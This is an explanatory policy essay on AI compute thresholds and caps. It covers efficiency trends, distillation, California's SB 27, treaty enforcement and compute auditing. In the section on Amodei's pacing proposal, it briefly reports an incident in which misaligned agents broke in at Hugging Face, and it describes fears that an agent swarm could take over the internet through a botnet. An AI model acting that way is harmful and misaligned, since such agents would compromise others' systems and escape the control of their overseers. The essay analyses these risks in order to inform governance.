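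No single estimate of how fast efficiency improves deserves much weight. Epoch AI found that published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers often keep their compute secret, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and some of the highest estimates come from trends fitted to a handful of models. At a tenfold yearly rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain such a gain, since the two models are not that different, and suspects that better training data accounts for much of it.

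Another explanation is that some improvements help mainly in large runs. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that progress so far has mostly helped large runs. If so, a developer working far below the threshold gains less than the headline rates suggest.

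Small models have still improved greatly. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. But even the first model to reach that score took only about 10^23 FLOP. Regulators need to know how quickly the required compute falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, where there are far fewer models to measure.

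Whatever the rate, a regulator who wants to keep catching models with the same capability has to lower the threshold over time, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out. Eventually the training run needed to reach that capability might fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, which is a more serious problem for compute caps than for thresholds.

### Getting more capability from less counted compute

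General progress helps everyone. Developers can also use particular techniques that separate a model's capability from the compute that the law counts.

Distillation is the clearest case. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using 3 percent of the compute needed to train the teacher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the student's developer does not have to count the teacher's compute. But distillation depends on an existing, stronger model, and if that model was above the threshold, the regulator has already had a chance to examine the capability. Regulators can therefore still use a threshold to spot a new danger, but not to identify everyone who has the capability a year later.

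Reinforcement learning after pre-training causes a different problem, because it can produce a leading model with less total compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by expanding this later stage on a smaller model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges that GPT-5 probably took less compute, although it did better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 was not a "frontier model" under the definition California adopted a month after its release. However, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to change that conclusion.

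California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but the total can still understate a model's capability if the method gets more capability out of each operation. Epoch estimated the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. It also expected GPT-5 to be an exception, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

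Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which no threshold in force counts. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives one estimate, that using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts inference compute about tenfold. Conversely, Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thought that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have escaped SB 1047 for this reason.

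This saving requires extra inference, which someone has to pay for every time they use the model. That expense matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers but much less to a person who wants help with one attack.

Decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run across several data centres, is often on the same list but only partly belongs there, because the total number of operations stays about the same and so does the developer's legal duty. It does make the run harder to detect. Hyperdimensional points out that a customer who splits the run can keep each order below the amount of compute that triggers an identity check. The machines would have to exchange updates constantly over long distances, and Ball was unsure whether this could work between data centres with different owners. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars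 on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. That argument is persuasive for runs of that size, but runs worth hiding will cost less as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

Specialised models can be far below the threshold from the start. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. It also notes that Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, reportedly took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. A regulator worried about biological design tools or fake sexual images would need a separate, much lower threshold or a different kind of rule.

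### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 only months after o1 appeared. DeepSeek had used less training compute, and public reaction centred on how cheap the model had been to train. No DeepSeek model appears on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so R1 was probably below both the EU and American thresholds. This made it a good example for critics of thresholds, because it alarmed governments and investors but probably would not have triggered the heavier duties in either place.

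DeepSeek's low training cost was less surprising than it seemed. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, any training run below 10^25 operations costs less than about $7 million. The cost of a single run also excludes failed experiments, salaries, and the compute behind any other model whose outputs went into the training data. Epoch AI finds it easy to explain how quickly DeepSeek caught up if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

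DeepSeek was not unusually efficient for a large developer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much.

DeepSeek was also following a path OpenAI had already taken. The episode is good evidence that a capability can spread below a threshold within months of appearing, but not that a company with little compute can reach a new capability first, which is what would undermine a threshold as an early warning.

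### From capability to harm

Medicine also uses a numerical threshold for low birth weight, and aviation uses one for the risk that an aircraft will hit an obstacle near an airport. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that sells language models, argues that these thresholds work because good evidence connects the measurement directly to the harm. In AI, the harm also depends on what data the developer used, what safety work it did, and where people use the model.

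The main early critique of compute thresholds was *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Hooker, the head of Cohere's research lab. Hooker accepted that some risks grow with scale. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorise more rare details from their training data, which can expose private information. But both effects appear in models far below 10^25 FLOP, so the thresholds are too high for these harms.

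For catastrophic harms, the argument is that a model must be very capable before it can give real help with, say, a biological weapon. This is plausible, but studies of MMLU-Pro scores do not test it. A high score on a general exam does not show that a model can help a novice in a laboratory or that its safeguards would fail. Capability may be necessary for this kind of harm but far from sufficient.

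Hooker also challenged the link between compute and capability. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of large models scored below the best small ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having less than 5 percent as many parameters.

These examples prove less than they seem to. They compare models by parameters, but compute also depends on how much text the developer trained them on. None of the four models is on Epoch's list of those above 10^25. Mertens and colleagues agree with Hooker that efficient small models can do remarkably well far below the frontier, but their evidence supports compute as a measure of capability near the legal thresholds.

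Hooker also objected that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. This objection has held up better. Zhang and colleagues have since shown that average test scores are fairly predictable from compute, but it is harder to predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear, which lawmakers would need to know to choose the number well.

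Hooker also complained that the rules did not specify which operations to count. This left loopholes and encouraged developers to manage their compute count instead of the risk. The European Commission's guidelines have since filled many of those gaps, but not the one for distillation.

Finally, Hooker pointed out that no model then in use had reached the American threshold, and inferred that governments were attending to speculative future risks while deployed models were already doing harm. Van der Geest makes the same complaint. The underlying question is how a government with few technical staff should use their time.

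### More models above a fixed line

The situation Hooker described did not last. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models that Epoch estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, and Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. Only two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative.

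These counts should rise quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By the start of 2030, it forecast more than 200, with a range of 61 to 528 across the scenarios. The forecast covers only publicly known models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so V3 and R1, for example, count once. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

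In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), Ball argued that governments face a dilemma. If a government raises its threshold as the largest models grow, the rule will cover only a few big companies that already test their models, while smaller models reach the same capabilities unexamined. If it leaves the threshold alone, the rule will gradually cover much of the industry.

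He also thought compute was an odd thing to regulate because it is a cost that AI companies already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them one more reason to use less. Banks, by contrast, still want to grow even though American banking law puts heavier duties on larger banks. Apart from reporting duties, Ball preferred to adapt existing law and develop voluntary standards for testing.

The dilemma is real, but how much it matters depends on what the rules require for each model. A regulator can probably cope with 200 models if each requires a short notification and a set of tests, but probably not if each requires a licence.

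### Moving the line

Supporters of thresholds have an answer to the first half of Ball's dilemma. Leading models tend to arrive in waves with similar compute and similar abilities, according to Transformer. A government could set the threshold between the present wave and the next, test every model above it for dangerous abilities, and restrict only those that fail. If the whole new wave is harmless, the government raises the threshold and waits for the next wave. To cover reasoning models, it could also count inference compute, or include any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold.

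A training compute threshold is a sensible way to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears. It is of little use afterwards, because the same ability will spread to smaller models while the threshold goes up. Transformer acknowledges but does not answer the question of whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

A regulator could also define the threshold relative to the leading model, so that it moves automatically. Suppose it covered every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. When Grok-3 came out, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On Epoch AI's median forecast, it would cover about 11 new models in 2030, a manageable number, though the scenarios range from 3 to 56. Hooker also proposed a relative threshold, set at a percentile of the models released that year, and wanted to combine several measures into an index of risk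 instead of relying on compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "frontier" by performance, as any system no more than a year behind the best.

Relative thresholds keep the regulator's workload steady, but a given capability falls below them faster than below a fixed threshold. In Epoch's median forecast, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold tied to it would rise at the same rate. If the compute needed for that capability fell tenfold over the same year, a model trained with exactly the threshold amount could be matched a year later by one trained with 1/46 of the new threshold. This is acceptable if defences improve as quickly as the leading models, but not if the capability is help with a pandemic virus, which is as dangerous from the twentieth-best model as from the best.

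Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by a model's gain in efficiency. In principle this would correct for decay, but regulators would first need to know the gain, and estimates of it still vary widely.

### California's verdict

In June 2025, the expert group that Governor Newsom announced when he vetoed SB 1047 published its report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that thresholds based on training compute "should not be used alone". Such thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a cheap initial filter to identify developers that deserve more scrutiny.

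The group recognised compute's advantages, chiefly that developers can estimate it before they build a model. Most of its objections were the ones above: efficiency gains, the shift to inference, the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data, and the large differences in how much compute text, image and other models need. It added that compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model.

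The group generally advised choosing a measure that matches the purpose of the law. A state that wants to spare start-ups can look at a company's size. A state worried about misuse can look at a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, and one worried about widespread disruption can look at how many people or businesses depend on the model. The EU's AI Act already lets regulators consider several of these, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

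Each alternative has defects. There is little agreement on which tests of dangerous abilities to trust, and the results are available only after a developer has built the model. User numbers are available even later, and the developer of an openly released model may never know them. The group also warned against ordinary measures of company size, because DeepSeek and even some of the leading American developers are small by conventional standards. California's SB 53, which followed three months later, combined compute with company revenue. This was consistent with the advice not to use compute alone, but revenue is the kind of measure the group had warned against.

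The group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Those that discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all accepted that the thresholds have significant flaws. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" among researchers. Some think compute thresholds are desirable if governments design them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only in combination with more direct measures of risk. Bommasani puts Heim and Koessler in the first camp and the California group in the last. The two are closer than this grouping suggests, since Heim and Koessler also want to use compute only to decide which models get further scrutiny.

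## Caps on computing power

A company that reaches a compute cap has to stop, so errors in counting compute matter more for caps than for thresholds. A counting error can block harmless research or let a dangerous project go ahead. No government has yet put a cap into force, so the arguments for and against caps are based on proposals, calculations and one new bill.

Absolute caps limit the size of a training run or computing cluster, while allocation caps limit only the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable.

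### Absolute caps

Most proposals for absolute caps come from people who want an international agreement against superintelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals by how each would enforce its limits.

The proposed training limits differ by a factor of 1,000. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP and limit the running speed of finished models to 10^20 operations per second. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025) would cap training at 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

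Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times Scher's. It is higher than the amount of computing used to train any model on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, so it would not have stopped any training that companies had done by then. Scher's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would ban repeating the 33 largest runs on that list. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach Scher's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and Aguirre's limit of 10^27 in almost eight years.

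A proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) relies more on permission. Developers would need a licence, and an authority would have to approve a training run before it began. The three proposals overlap a good deal on enforcement, as this selection from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows.

| Measure | Aguirre | Miotti and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
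| Remote "kill-switches" for chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of where chips are | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on how owners use compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licences for developers or users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspectors inside data centres | No | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite search for hidden sites | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moving chips into monitored sites | No | No | Yes |
| Limits on chip production | No | No | Yes |

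Enforcement would start with the chip supply, because few companies can make the parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could block transfers to anywhere else. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

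Inspectors would check what the chips in a registered data centre were doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If they were still unsure, they could switch the machines off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even under a low cap, although the cost would rise as more sites came under inspection.

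Cloud companies would report on their customers, because someone could rent legally held chips for a prohibited training run. Miotti and colleagues would have these companies verify their customers' identities, and all three proposals include reports on how compute is used.

The hardest task is finding chips that nobody has declared. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI located the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners.

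Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller data centres are harder to identify because their cooling equipment is less visible and there are many more buildings to check. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt. At 40 percent utilisation, as in the earlier example, it would exceed Scher's limit in about a month.

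Someone evading a cap could also spread a training run over several small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors would probably catch this, because evidence at one site can lead them to the others. It concedes that encrypted connections and misleading traffic could make the search difficult. MIRI wants an agreement to limit computing power, so it has reason to be optimistic, and nobody has tested whether inspectors would catch such a run.

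Policymakers therefore face a trade-off. A cap as high as Aguirre's is relatively easy to police because breaking it takes an enormous cluster, but models can keep improving beneath it as training methods become more efficient. A cap as low as Scher's restrains development much more, but inspectors would have to look for sites that resemble ordinary buildings. Efficiency gains also put pressure on governments to lower any cap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection of hidden sites would fail first.

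The analysis excludes ordinary consumer graphics cards. If these became powerful enough to matter, inspectors would have to monitor far more people.

### Allocation caps

An allocation cap applies to a few well-known companies, so the regulator mostly doesn't have to search for hidden sites. It does have to find out what those companies use their chips for.

The most detailed scheme is the November 2026 proposal by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it. Companies would first publish audited accounts of how they use compute. Then the companies themselves, or the law, would limit the share of compute that goes to capability research.

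The accounts begin with a log of every job on the company's chips, with the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. For a research job, the company also records which employee was responsible and which code and data the job used. For a customer's request, it records the customer's account or access key, the model, the amount of text, and whether it will train on the exchange. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

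Next the company converts different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Work counts as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This includes training, experiments on new methods, preparing training data, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company also estimates how many chips are idle.

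The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability research, so that outsiders could judge whether the label was fair. Larsen and Dean would put these disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later into financial reports or another channel that carries real liability.

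Finally, an independent auditor checks the accounts. With these accounts in place, a company or regulator can set the cap. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
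| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capability share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent because it includes the first two rows. The company uses as much compute as before, but most of the compute it takes from research goes to customers, whose share more than doubles.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They do not think a year is enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

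### Hiding research from the auditor

Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under considerable pressure. Nobody has yet built such a system, so this estimate has not been tested.

Even a 6 percent error could matter. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than a 20 percent cap allows. Under a 15 percent cap, the same error could put a company 40 percent over the limit.

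Larsen and Dean are particularly worried about two loopholes. A company could do capability research on chips outside the audited accounts, for example through another firm, or it could label the research as something else. Either could happen without a deliberate lie, because employees who want more compute will look for generous readings of the rules. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives.

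The second loophole is hard to close because so much research improves models in several ways at once. Making a model better at following instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability research and would not worry about activities that use little compute. They note that a regulator could avoid the problem by counting everything an AI company does, but they reject this because it would leave no room for safety research or for serving the public.

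An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggested minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety work. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. An auditor would not have to decide whether the safety work was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results. If it passed off capability research as safety work, its competitors would get that research too. This would discourage misclassification, but some safety research deals with weaknesses that nobody should publish, so the rule's effectiveness would depend partly on which work was exempt.

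### Amodei's waiting periods

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the slowdown a mainstream proposal in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for it because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

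Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to letting such evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and a broader rule to pace the frontier. The paper still described a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

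The speed limit requires a company that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters story that Parekh cites.

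During the wait, Anthropic may use every chip it has for capability research, provided it uses older models to help, so the wait does not cap compute. Amodei's broader pacing rule would block training or deployment when capability gains outpaced safety gains, so it does not depend on the amount of compute either. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which delays one use of compute without limiting the total.

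A cap slows research immediately, because the company has fewer chips for experiments. A waiting period has more effect when AI does most of the research, because the newest model then gives the greatest advantage. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) therefore say they would ideally combine the two, but slightly prefer a cap if they have to choose.

A regulator that imposes a waiting period must still audit compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that an auditor must know about all of a company's chips to be sure none is running the forbidden model. The company might also pose as its own customer, or pay to use a rival's newest model for research.

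Lifland also objects to delaying only training runs, because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and the company can apply them all at once when training resumes. This objection applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, although the company says it is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security, which should reduce the build-up of unused methods.

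### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

On December 7, 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would put both a cap and a waiting period into law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor the bill. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they are frank about its weaknesses.

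The bill applies to any "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay. From April 1, 2027, such a company could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

The waiting period would begin on the same day. For a time after last changing a frontier model's weights, the developer could only train the model further, test it, offer it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate research or improve its training methods. The bill leaves both numbers blank, so nobody can yet say how strict it would be.

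Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research, reducing risk and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The reports would also cover the capabilities of the developers' models and the results of staff surveys, including how much AI speeds up employees' work.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could change the limits on compute, restrict the internal use of models that automate research, or require a minimum share for reducing risk. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Allowing the cap to be adjusted is sensible given how uncertain its effects are, but these powers would give an office that normally prepares for fires and earthquakes a great deal of influence over the AI industry.

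Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. They mainly object that both limits cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models. Because the threshold is fixed while training methods are improving fast, a new model below the threshold may also beat the larger, older ones that the waiting period allows. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

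The bill also requires independent checks of the monthly reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and gives the regulator no power to audit before then. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and would presumably choose the method that gave the lowest total for its research. A start-up not covered by the law could use a large company's newest model to do research and sell the results to that company.

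The penalties are civil. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation and seek fines for each day of it, up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage, which is also blank, matters more than the $1 million, which a company spending billions on research could easily pay.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. One OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, liked other parts of it but worried about limiting compute by percentage. Under a percentage cap, a company that doubles its chips is allowed to double its research, so the richest developers can buy faster progress.

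Mowshowitz also endorses AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Another package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law could override some of these proposals for three years.

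### How long a cut would last

A cap on research compute slows progress only as long as researchers cannot make up the loss by using their compute better. Larsen and Dean's illustration and a recent measurement of AI researchers can be used to estimate how long making up the loss might take.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. They gave 20 models from 2023 to 2026 eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on, and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. A model counted as twice as efficient as the best expert if it reached the same score with half the experimental compute. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

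In the illustration, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. The company keeps 20/66 of its research compute, or about 30 percent. To get the same results from it, researchers would have to be 3.3 times as efficient. That takes 1.72 doublings, because 2^1.72 is about 3.3, and

1.72 × 3.0 months ≈ 5.2 months

If the trend applied to all research, choosing better experiments would offset the cut in about five months. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the estimated time to offset the cut ranges from roughly three to nine months. Under a 15 percent cap, the central estimate rises to a little over six months.

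"Offset" here means only that research returns to its original pace. Without the cap, the company would have had both the better methods and all of its chips, so its research would be moving at 3.3 times that pace. On these assumptions, the cap still has an effect after five months, leaving the company permanently about five months behind where it would have been.

The delay could also be longer, because the models that choose experiments are products of research too. If the cap slows their improvement, efficiency will take longer to double. That may be part of why Larsen and Dean expect a 15 percent cap to cause a delay of a year.

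But eight tasks are a weak basis for a forecast about a whole industry. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem, so they did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving. The measure leaves out engineering failures and the long wait for a large training run. Some methods that work in small experiments fail at full scale, and the only way to find out is to run them at that scale. The three-month figure is also based on less than a year of models. From 2023 to December 2025, efficiency doubled every 14 months, and at that rate the offset would take two years.

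Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for others to judge how closely the tasks resemble real research.

The same trend gives a rough estimate of how much a waiting period would reduce efficiency. A model 14 days behind the newest would be only about 10 percent less efficient at choosing experiments, and one 90 days behind would be about half as efficient. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore much milder than the one Amodei wants in law.

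### Who should set the pace

Amodei's company, Anthropic, was leading the AI race when he proposed slowing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and would not survive a serious conflict with its interests. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

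Karpf is most sceptical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Evaluators would depend on the AI industry if it paid them well, and would want jobs there if they were badly paid. Karpf expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He would prefer regulators to enforce existing law and hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

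Karpf's warning is a strong objection to voluntary pacing but a weaker one to a legal cap. A statute would bind Anthropic even when the cap became inconvenient, and Amodei's November outline calls for mandatory testing by government or licensed outsiders. Mowshowitz adds that the California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since smaller competitors would escape the restrictions. But the warning still applies to the details of SB 27, because developers would choose how to count their own compute, with no outside check until late 2028, and so would largely regulate themselves.

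### Foreign competitors

An American cap would not bind Chinese companies. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A one-year delay could therefore eliminate that lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the lead in research matters less than the lead in chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so even if the two countries' models were equally good, American companies and agencies could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack also argues that a lead of a few months is worth little while Chinese hackers can steal a model's weights, and that slower development would give companies time to improve their security.

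Lifland and colleagues argued in August that slowing AI development in the United States would slow it in China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. The size of the effect would depend on how much those companies rely on American work.

By Parrack's own figures, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If the American company cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 66 to 20 percent and the Chinese one stayed at 66, the American company would have only 1.06 times as much compute for that research. At 15 percent, it would have 0.8 times as much. A cap of around 20 percent would therefore eliminate nearly all of an individual company's advantage in research compute, even though the country as a whole would keep its advantage in running models.

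The comparison would be worse for the United States if China pooled its chips in one national project, or if export controls on chips failed. Parrack considers both possibilities and still concludes that the United States could tolerate pacing. Given these numbers, that conclusion holds only if officials can loosen the cap quickly and the export controls remain effective.

### Lost benefits

Slower AI progress also delays new medicines and economic growth. Amodei accepts this, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

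An allocation cap immediately makes up for some of the loss it causes. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, customers get far more compute, which should make service cheaper or faster, or let more people use the best existing models. However, they have to wait longer for better models. Whether the gain outweighs the delay depends on how much better those models would have been.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting the services that customers lose. In the main version, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Of the rules Gan tested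 that also cut capability research, the best reduced the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

That result conflicts with Larsen and Dean's proposal to take compute from research and give most of it to customers. If Gan is right, a law requiring more safety research might achieve nearly as much as a cap. But the percentages depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces danger, a rate nobody has measured. If more money and chips cannot produce safety knowledge quickly, extra time is more valuable and the case for slowing capability research is stronger.

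### Power and surveillance

Governments could abuse the tools used to enforce a cap. Under Scher's treaty, governments would gather AI chips into monitored sites and could cut the power to a whole site from one place. That would be useful in an emergency, but it would also let a government disable a political opponent's computers. Even a well-intentioned regulator would be deciding which companies could advance.

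Supporters answer that uncapped development also concentrates power. A company whose AI improved itself in secret could gain an advantage that voters had never agreed to. Westover and Sheffield want companies to keep serving outside customers partly because this spreads access to AI and knowledge of what it can do. A published percentage that applies to every large developer also leaves officials less discretion than a licence for each training run. Lifland and colleagues make a similar point about the long-term option they prefer, a limit on the risk each company may create. They say it would be more precise than a compute share but easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

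A cap on computing power would reduce the privacy of people who have nothing to do with AI research. To separate customer use from secret research, a compute log has to connect each request to an account, and in Larsen and Dean's scheme it would often include the transcript. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles. AI companies already hold many of these conversations, but a cap would give them a legal reason to keep the records and give auditors a reason to read them.

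Customers with a no-retention agreement would keep their transcripts private, so a company could disguise its own research as the traffic of such a customer. Detecting this would require either reading more private conversations or finding evidence that does not depend on their content, such as which chips ran the job, who paid, and whether the output went back into training. Auditors could look mainly at totals and open a few randomly chosen records under strict confidentiality. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a developer prove what it trained without revealing the data.

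Absolute caps raise different privacy problems. Some of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include monitoring where AI researchers work, interviewing them, and using signals intelligence to find hidden sites. The lower the cap, the more people and buildings fall under suspicion. If only a 10,000-chip cluster could break the cap, inspectors would have to watch a few hundred companies at most. If a rack of chips in an office could break it, they would have to watch ordinary businesses, universities and anyone who rents a modest amount of computing power.

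## Rules on uses that affect people's rights

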